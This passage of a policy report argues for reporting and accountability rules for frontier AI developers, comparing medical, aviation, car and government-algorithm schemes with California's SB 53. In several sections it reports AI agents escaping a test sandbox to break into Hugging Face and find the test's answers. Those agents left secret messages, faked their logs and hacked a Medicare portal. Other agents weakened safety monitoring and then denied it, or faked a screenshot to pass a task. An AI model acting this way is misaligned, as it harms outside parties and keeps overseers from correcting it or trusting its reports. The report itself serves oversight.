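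That condition is worth copying, because Waymo's changes after similar incidents in May hadn't solved the problem. A frontier developer might likewise fix the hole its agents escaped through without fixing the cause of the escape. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that the fix works on new cases before the developer resumes the activity.

### Failures that look like ordinary medicine

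Companies usually know when an airbag has inflated, but they may never learn that an AI tool missed a tumour, because the patient finds out months later and nobody connects the delay with the software. Reports about AI medical devices go to MAUDE, a US database that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built for all medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well MAUDE captures problems specific to AI. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices at the time.

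The published figures suggest that medical device reporting captures few near misses. Among 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, 16% (about 43) described actual harm and only 4% (about 11) described near misses, according to *From model failure to system harm*. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. At that ratio, 43 reports of harm would be accompanied by roughly 190 reports of harmless incidents. The categories don't match exactly, but 11 is far below 190.

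*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of cleared AI devices had reports of adverse events after they went on sale, and 5.8% had been recalled. Some recalled devices must therefore have had no such report, so companies and regulators can't have relied only on reports of harm to find faults. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may have been safer, or people may have been worse at noticing when they failed, but the database can't show which.

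Its coding is also coarse. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 top-level types of device problem, one of which covers all software, including AI. A program that freezes and a model that does worse on some patients could therefore get the same code. Reports also need to name the software version, since nearly 45% of the radiology AI devices in one analysis had been updated. Without the version, an analyst can't tell whether hospitals are still using the faulty one. Reports on frontier models need it too, since those models change much more often.

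### Confidential reports in aviation and rail

The best-known scheme for reporting near misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. NASA, which isn't a regulator, runs the scheme on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airline regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim say the scheme has revealed hazards that no other source had.

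The US rail regulator then copied the scheme, again with NASA running it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. In Kenya, the same teaching contract had worked less well under a different organisation. NASA ran both reporting schemes, and the difference came from the industry, so a trusted administrator isn't enough to make a scheme work.

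Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as airlines to report incidents voluntarily, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. The AI industry also has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a single refusal could leave a large gap in the reports. Reporting by the companies themselves should therefore be compulsory.

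A voluntary channel would still be useful for employees. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, but the aviation scheme supports the same conclusion. Wei and Heim also found that schemes seldom succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing companies for them, because a reporter who fears a fine will say less. A state could therefore require companies to report to a regulator and let employees report near misses confidentially to a body with no power to punish.

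### What frontier developers must report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois use an identical definition. In the text of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it has four categories:

1. somebody accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury;
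2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
3. a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to a guide by METR (2026).

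Under the first category, even if someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. By then, the best chance to limit the damage would have passed.

The reports can contain very little detail. California requires the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. New York's law requires the same four things, according to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a confidential portal. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but Cal OES must produce an anonymised annual summary from January 2027.

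### The Hugging Face breach under the four categories

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the intrusion.

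Arnold and Llerena applied the legal definition to the breach soon afterwards:

| Category | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, with death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because the damage was far below the threshold |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

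An incident falls into the fourth category only if it meets three conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task. The behaviour probably fell outside what the test was designed to produce, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the link to mass casualties is indirect.

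At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

That defence is reasonable for most cybersecurity incidents. An office that watches for AI catastrophes has little to learn from a criminal tricking an employee into revealing a password. But in July the attacker was the developer's own model. Incidents of that kind are much rarer and much closer to what the law is about.

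Some of the evidence on deception also arrived too late for the hearing. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. At the end of August, outside investigators, who had only restricted access from OpenAI, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their logs. These findings make the first condition easier to meet, but they don't settle the question of catastrophic risk. The order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that a developer must know a great deal about an incident before the law requires it to file a report, even though reports are meant to uncover those facts.

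### The cases that OpenAI disclosed later

OpenAI voluntarily published many more cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) puts the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Reuters linked OpenAI to a further incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident or the ones Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

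Two cases OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to the fourth category than the Hugging Face breach does. According to ABC News, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A developer that can't explain an event can easily conclude that the event doesn't demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, and is then not required to report it.

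Voluntary disclosure has been more extensive than a sceptic would have predicted, but it is slow and nobody can check whether it is complete. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

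A broader Californian definition wouldn't have solved Australia's problem, because the report would have gone to a confidential portal in California. Victims need a separate right to hear from the developer, because they can change passwords, check what the agent touched and look for damage that the developer can't see.

### The European Union's duty

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold than the American state laws. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

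- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is therefore enough, even without evidence of a catastrophic risk. But most of this definition still applies only after harm has occurred. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by giving companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights. The Hugging Face breach seems much more likely to be reportable under the code than under SB 53, although that would depend on how serious the AI Office considered it and on whether the duty covered an unreleased model. According to METR's guide, companies that decline to sign the code, such as Meta, must show that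 they comply with the Act in some other way.

### What a frontier scheme can borrow

A frontier reporting scheme should set duties as clear as those in NHTSA's order. Whether two vehicles touched is a question of fact, but a developer could argue at length over whether a model was deceptive, and it is best placed to win that argument. Wei and Heim describe how, when NHTSA was vague about which defect documents it wanted, car makers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for those same faults. The order's rule that the reporting deadline runs from an allegation is also worth copying, because SB 53 counts its 15 days from when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", and the developer may take weeks to recognise one.

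A frontier regulator should require developers to file a report every month even if they have had no incidents. NHTSA had a similar rule for companies with no crashes but dropped it in 2025. That saves a lot of paperwork for more than a hundred companies, but six frontier developers would file only 72 short statements a year, and each would be a claim that somebody could later prove false. Without such statements, if California's first annual summary is empty, readers won't know whether nothing happened, nothing met the definition or developers didn't comply. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

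Central analysis of incident reports also applies to frontier AI, where developers need it more. If three developers each have one agent that edits its own logs, each may treat it as an oddity, and only someone who sees all three reports will suspect a common cause. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates. Reporting for frontier AI could become similarly fragmented, with three states and the EU each collecting reports. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal scheme, which could reduce the duplication. Arnold and Llerena also want states to share more of what they collect, and they criticise laws that restrict the sharing of developers' internal-use assessments.

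Protection for people who report incidents should cover only honest reports. In the Cruise case, prosecutors charged the company over a false record, not over the crash itself. A frontier law could similarly limit the use of a prompt and complete report against the company that filed it, while punishing false or missing reports heavily. The protection shouldn't cover the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it.

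### Why waiting for harm fails

A trigger based on harm works for cars because harm is frequent. NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day reports on automated driving systems a year, or 54 a week. If a new software fault starts causing serious crashes, the reports will probably show a pattern while most of the damage can still be prevented.

For frontier models, the same kind of trigger could produce no reports for years. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If one in 300 unauthorised actions by AI agents did enough damage to meet California's definition, the chance that the state had received no reports after 100 unauthorised actions would be (299/300)^100, or about 72%. On average, the state would receive its first report after 300 of these actions, and by then a disaster would have happened. Nobody knows the real proportion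 for frontier models, but the wait would be longer if disasters were rarer.

### A trigger for frontier developers

An alternative is to define incidents by what happened instead of by the damage. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests that developers write down the claims on which a model's safety depends, then report within 24 hours any event that weakens one of them. Arnold and Llerena want reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose a failure of safety or security. Combining these ideas with NHTSA's gives a possible rule. A frontier developer would have to report when it has notice, including an unconfirmed allegation, that:

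1. somebody has accessed, copied or changed a frontier model's weights without authority;
2. a model has acted on a computer system or account that nobody authorised it to use;
3. a model has disabled or evaded a safeguard, or falsified the records used to monitor it, outside a closed test of that behaviour; or
4. an event has contradicted a claim about catastrophic risk that the developer relied on to approve a use of the model.

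If an incident involved a model's weights or affected anyone outside the company, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the victim and 72 hours to send a brief first report. All other incidents would go into a monthly report, required even when there was nothing to report. The rule would cover internal tests as well as public use.

Applied to known and likely events, it would give these results:

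| Event | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Yes, within 72 hours |
| The breach of Australia's Medicare portal | Yes, within 72 hours, and Australia within 24 |
| Theft of a model's weights, with nobody hurt | Yes, within 72 hours |
| An agent that weakens its own monitoring | Yes, in the monthly report |
| An agent that fakes a screenshot to pass a coding task | No, unless it contradicts a safety claim |
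| A criminal who tricks an employee into revealing a password | No, unless the criminal reaches the weights |

The last row meets the California office's objection, since most cybersecurity incidents at AI companies would stay outside the rule. But the third clause could still overwhelm the regulator with reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose six developers each record 20,000 minor events a year in which an agent bypasses a safeguard. Reporting each one separately would produce 120,000 reports, more than 12 times what NHTSA receives. At two hours each, they would take 240,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 120 people, and the few important ones would be hard to find.

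Developers could instead report each cause once, with a count of the events and a few examples. If each developer's 20,000 events came from 40 causes, the regulator would receive 240 reports. Even at 40 hours each, these would take 9,600 hours to prepare, half the time NHTSA's scheme takes. One analyst spending a working day on each report could read them all in a year.

Grouping could let developers hide a new and alarming event under a familiar heading. A second team could check for this by drawing 100 raw events at random from each developer's logs. If five of the 100 were under the wrong heading, about 1,000 of the 20,000 probably were, and the regulator could demand a recount. The fourth clause has a similar weakness, since a developer that makes only vague claims about safety will seldom contradict them. The law would have to specify which claims a developer must make.

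The rule would need changes, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology moves faster than prescriptive rules can. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the list of reportable events as it learns which ones matter. NHTSA has done this with cars. In 2025 it stopped asking for reports of many minor collisions, after reading thousands of reports and finding that those cases were seldom useful. California started with a narrow definition, so it has no comparable set of reports from which to learn what it can safely leave out.

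## Applying accountability lessons from government algorithms

An incident report gives a regulator facts, but someone must also be accountable for what happened. Accountability is a named party's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a body that can impose consequences. Several governments have tried to create that duty for their own use of algorithms, and their successes and failures are well documented.

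When a city uses a fraud-detection model, accountability means that a particular official has to defend the model before a council that can end the project or remove the official. This is easy to confuse with transparency and liability. Publishing the model's error rate is transparency, but a city can publish every detail of a model without anyone having to answer for it. If a court orders the city to compensate someone the model wrongly flagged, that is liability, and the city can pay without explaining itself.

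### Canada's impact assessments

Canadian federal departments have had to assess the risks of automated decision systems since April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score is reduced by 15%. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

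Suppose a benefits tool scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. That makes it Level III, or high impact. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II.

The form has a field for the name of the senior official responsible for the programme. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must publish the final results and update them when the system changes. A law on frontier models could copy all of this.

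The scoring would work badly for frontier models, because low scores in some areas can offset a severe danger in another. Questions about impact carry at most 52 of the 169 points, fewer than questions about data. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision but zero elsewhere would reach only 36%, or Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a possible catastrophe should trigger the strictest requirements regardless of the other answers.

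The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On a risk question, this means an unknown risk is scored as a low one. The department must repeat the assessment before it launches the system, when it should know more. A frontier developer may still not know at launch whether its model can recognise when it is being tested, so an unknown answer should count as a high risk.

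The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found only 22 published assessments by August 2024. Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, listed 409 systems. Departments may not have broken any rules, because the assessment covers only automated decision systems, while the register also includes office chatbots and projects still in development. But outsiders can't easily tell which of the 409 systems needed an assessment, and New York City created the same difficulty with its hiring audits.

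### What registers and self-reports leave out

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register as a step towards public trust. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry and found that 86% of the systems are for internal use. About a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to interpret a tool's output or recognise its failures. The study covered only the register, so departments may train their staff better than the entries suggest. Das and colleagues still warn that the register offers "visibility without contestability", because people can see that a system exists but the register gives them no way to challenge it.

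Registers can also become less informative as they grow. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compared the US government's lists of its AI uses from 2023 to 2025. The lists covered a wider range of uses but contained less information about how agencies oversaw each one. The questions changed between releases, agencies had to give a full account only of high-impact uses, and new answers overwrote old ones. Frontier developers also revise their safety documents, so a regulator should ask the same core questions each year and keep every version.

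Companies disclose even less when they describe their own products voluntarily. Hundreds of vendors have filled in a standard 23-question form for American state and local governments. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 vendors and officials. Twenty-one of the forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Twenty-two forms disclosed little or nothing about training data. Vendors were much better at explaining what their tools were for.

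Vendors had a reason to write this way, because the completed forms are public and potential customers can search them. One vendor answered a question about performance by reporting how much time its tool saved. The forms were still useful because officials could follow up on vague answers. A legislator shouldn't expect such a form to replace a test.

Publicity seems to work better when an outsider chooses what to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a published audit of commercial face classifiers that researchers repeated a year later. The companies named in the first audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but another company, which the audit hadn't named, had not. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just a few companies.

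### Amsterdam's fairer fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model, Smart Check, on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check scored applicants on 15 factors, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people could understand, consulted outside experts and listed the project in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

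Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model carefully for bias but still had to choose which measure of fairness to use. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by this measure it was unfair to non-Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it was unfair to Dutch people. The city decided to equalise the first measure. No calculation could have shown that this was the right choice, so somebody had to be ready to defend it.

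The city adjusted the training data until most of the gap disappeared, then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

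In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. Accountability worked here because one person had the power to stop the project, had to explain himself to elected politicians, and had results on the two things the city had set out to measure. Stopping was also cheap, since the city had spent roughly €535,000 and could go back to using caseworkers.

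Accountability was much weaker before the pilot began. In March 2022, a council representing benefit recipients asked the city to end the experiment, but the council couldn't block it. Elected council members learned about the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it.

Some people involved thought the city had stopped too readily. Its own analysis had found that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals, and Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why the algorithm should meet a higher standard than they did. The objection is fair when a model replaces people who do the same job. It applies less to a frontier model's new abilities, such as attacking thousands of computer systems at once, because there is no older human process to compare them with.

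### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. The damage was not limited to a pilot. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, and that the office gave 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. An algorithm helped pick out suspects, but officials and harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. A fairer algorithm might have spread the penalties more evenly without making them less severe.

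Complaints from individuals didn't stop Dutch authorities from wrongly accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud. DutchNews.nl's *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a part, and that parents had been powerless to fight back. A broadcaster's reporting made the scandal public in 2018, about 14 years after the first cases, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

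Compensation has been slow and inaccurate. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that by January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and the state had recognised 33,335 as victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported that the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 people who weren't victims. If so, the mistaken payments total at least €600 million. Each wrong decision could in principle have been corrected, but the harm stopped being low-stakes when nobody corrected the decisions for years.

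### Rules that rely on a human reviewer

A common safeguard is to have a person check what the algorithm recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for this kind of oversight and found that the evidence suggests people can't do the checking the policies require. Green argues that these policies can make matters worse by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and helping agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

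Lack of time is part of the problem, as Green explained when quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). An official who has to review 80 cases in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which is enough to read a recommendation but seldom enough to investigate whether it is right.

Governments still rely on human review as a safeguard. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default in American rules for public-sector AI. Canada's system requires more human involvement at higher impact levels, so it relies most on the reviewer where mistakes would do the most harm.

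Green would instead hold the institution accountable. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that any human checks work, and the public would have to approve that justification before the agency could adopt it. Amsterdam did much of the preparatory work, but it only informed the elected council and should have asked it for a decision.

### Who answers for a shared model

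A duty to answer also fails if it falls on someone who can't see or fix the problem. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines hiring software that combines parts from several vendors. Under New York City's law, vendors can refuse to join an audit by citing trade secrets, so the employer answers for software it can't inspect. The paper reviews laws and earlier research, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

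Frontier AI has a similar problem on a larger scale, because one developer supplies its model to many organisations that put it to use, known as deployers. Suppose 5,000 companies each give the same model 1,000 tasks a month, and it does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. A typical company would see one such event in about eight years and might dismiss it as a fluke. Across all the companies, there would be 50 a month. The developer should therefore answer for faults in the model and collect reports about them, while each deployer answers for its own choices, such as giving an agent access to the payroll.

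Responsibility is clearer when a model causes harm before release, as in the Hugging Face breach. The developer built the model, ran it and chose the safeguards, so it can't blame a customer. But Canada requires its assessment only before a system goes into production, so a frontier law would need an earlier deadline, before risky internal tests.

### Two safeguards that fail at the frontier

A human reviewer can't approve every step a fast-moving agent takes. Approving the 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face breach at one minute each would have taken 283 hours, or about seven working weeks. But a person can set limits beforehand on what an agent does, which systems it reaches and how much it spends. Software then has to enforce those limits, and someone has to be accountable for setting them.

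Relying on affected individuals to complain fails too. A welfare applicant at least receives a letter refusing the benefit, but a patient whose operation is cancelled after a cyberattack on a hospital may never learn that an AI model was involved, and probably has no relationship with its developer. If the harm is a pandemic, complaints come far too late. The Dutch parents couldn't stop the harm even though they knew exactly which office was responsible, so people harmed by frontier models would need someone else to act for them.

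### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

The risk-management plan that SB 53 requires is much stronger than a voluntary form for vendors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a developer that violates its own plan breaks state law, and that it must publish a justification for any material change to the plan.

The developer writes the standard it must meet, so it has a reason to keep its promises vague. The state should require promises that are easy to check, such as stopping a test if an agent leaves its assigned network. Late amendments exempted false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California State Assembly analysis. This protects honest mistakes but gives developers another defence.

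California splits the job of holding developers to account between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives their reports, but LawAI says it has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. Unless the two offices work closely together, developers will explain themselves to an office that can't impose consequences, while the attorney general may not understand the technology.

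### Whistleblowers under SB 53

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law, for example by hiding an incident or ignoring its own plan. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who used it and quarterly updates to the board.

If a danger breaks no law, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, although frontier companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

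Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people know about a danger, and that each has a 20% chance of reporting it if the law protects them and no chance otherwise. If the law protects all ten, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If it protects only three, the chance falls to 49%.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Every employee can still report a violation, so "illusion" is too strong. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Employees can also sue, but the law's unclear remedies will probably make such cases long and expensive, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear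 mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, so even a protected warning may not lead to any action.

### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without waiting for each victim to work out what happened. Eight attorneys general did so in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Those suits concern harms to individual users, some of which families can see.

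California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns risks closer to those that frontier laws address. It alleges that the Hugging Face breach was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state's emergency office had earlier found the same breach to be below the reporting threshold, so a lawsuit can address conduct that a narrow reporting duty does not cover. Courts can also order a company to hand over documents, whereas METR's investigation was voluntary and OpenAI kept its safeguards out of it.

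The California case is only weeks old, so it can't yet show whether lawsuits make developers more careful. A suit can also take years, during which the developer may replace the model several times, and a settlement may keep the evidence private.

### What liability can't do

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help victims who never had a contract with the developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

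Liability encourages care because a company that causes harm has to pay for it. But a company can't pay more than it has. If p is the chance of a disaster, H the harm and A the company's assets, the most it can expect to pay is

p × min(H, A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $100 billion and the company has $20 billion. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected savings are:

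- **for society as a whole:** 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million
- **for the company:** 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million

The precaution is well worth its cost, but liability alone gives the company no financial reason to take it. The company would just break even if it had assets of $40 billion. Compulsory insurance could supply the missing $20 billion, but it would encourage care only if insurers charged less to companies that took the precaution. Insurers would have to set that discount without past catastrophes to learn from.

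Compensation also can't reverse the worst harms. Liability therefore suits harms that a company can afford to pay for and a court can trace, such as fraud or a break-in at another company. For anything larger, somebody has to be able to intervene before the harm occurs.

### Safeguards worth copying

A law on frontier AI should require a named executive to approve risky internal uses and answer to the regulator for them. Canada's form records a responsible official, while SB 53 places its main duties on companies. Naming an executive is useless if that person can't refuse approval, because the company could then blame someone who had no choice, much as agencies can blame the reviewers Green describes. The executive should also record the evidence behind each approval.

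The power to stop a system also carries over from Amsterdam, but an executive at a frontier developer would be more reluctant to use it. Groot Wassink ended a project that had cost about half a million euros, whereas a developer that halts a major model could fall months behind its rivals. The regulator therefore needs the same power, and everyone should know in advance the conditions for using it. Neither the developer nor the regulator can stop a model that somebody has already stolen, so the power has to cover storage and testing as well as release.

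A complaints route is still useful if it doesn't depend on the people harmed to complain. It should be open to employees, contractors, outside testers, deployers and companies whose systems an agent has attacked. California's incident portal, which is open to the public, is a start. But a company that discovers an agent's attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did, also needs an office that will investigate quickly and can order the developer to stop.

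## Testing adapted rules on frontier developers

Most lessons pass some of the five checks and fail others. Crash reporting for automated cars, for example, is a good model for setting clear duties, but its harm-based trigger comes too late for frontier models. The legislator's last step is to change the part that failed and test the new rule on frontier developers, because the new part has no track record. An incident trigger based on what a model did, whether or not it caused harm, is only a reasonable guess until developers have had to report incidents under it.

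### Acting too early or too late

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, describes an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. Singer and colleagues think SB 53 partly resolves this dilemma because it makes developers disclose evidence that later rules can use.

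In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue agents, California Governor Newsom revived the idea of a shutdown mechanism from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Even if he had signed the bill, a state shutdown order probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the company ended the intrusion itself days before OpenAI connected it to a test. The state more clearly lost two years in which it could have learned how fast a developer can switch off a model.

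The dilemma is less severe if the state can drop a rule that fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $100 million a year and has a 50% chance of preventing $300 million of harm a year. Otherwise it prevents nothing, and two years of use would show which is true. Over ten years, the expected net benefit is:

- **if the state adopts the rule permanently:** $500 million
- **if it waits two years, learns nothing and then adopts the rule permanently:** $400 million
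- **if it adopts the rule now and drops it after two years if it doesn't work:** $900 million

The third option loses its advantage if the test can't distinguish a good rule from a bad one, or if the legislature keeps a bad rule despite the result. Waiting can also be sensible when the evidence will arrive anyway, perhaps from another state. In that case, waiting would be worth $800 million in this example.

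OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly recommends agreeing on safeguards today, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Both positions fit the example, but disclosure alone produces only the evidence that developers have looked for. Learning from experience also has to include dropping rules that fail.

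### Why randomised trials are mostly impossible

A rule produces useful evidence if someone who doesn't work for the developer measures the outcome before the rule takes effect, and if everyone knows in advance which result would count as failure. The measurement also needs a denominator, because ten unauthorised actions in a thousand agent runs are far more worrying than ten in a million.

Very few companies develop frontier models, so legislators can't test a rule on hundreds of them, as researchers did with factories in Gujarat. Suppose there are six developers and a lottery puts three of them under a new rule. Even if all three did better than all the others, a useless rule would produce that result by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Anything less clear-cut would be unconvincing. Developers also copy one another's practices, and few legislators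 would exempt half of the most dangerous companies for an experiment.

Researchers can still randomise within a company, for example by drawing lots to decide when a test happens or which team it involves. Each developer can then provide dozens of trials, although the results apply only to that developer.

### Comparing California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws take effect at different times, as a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows:

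| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers must have a safety framework | From 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
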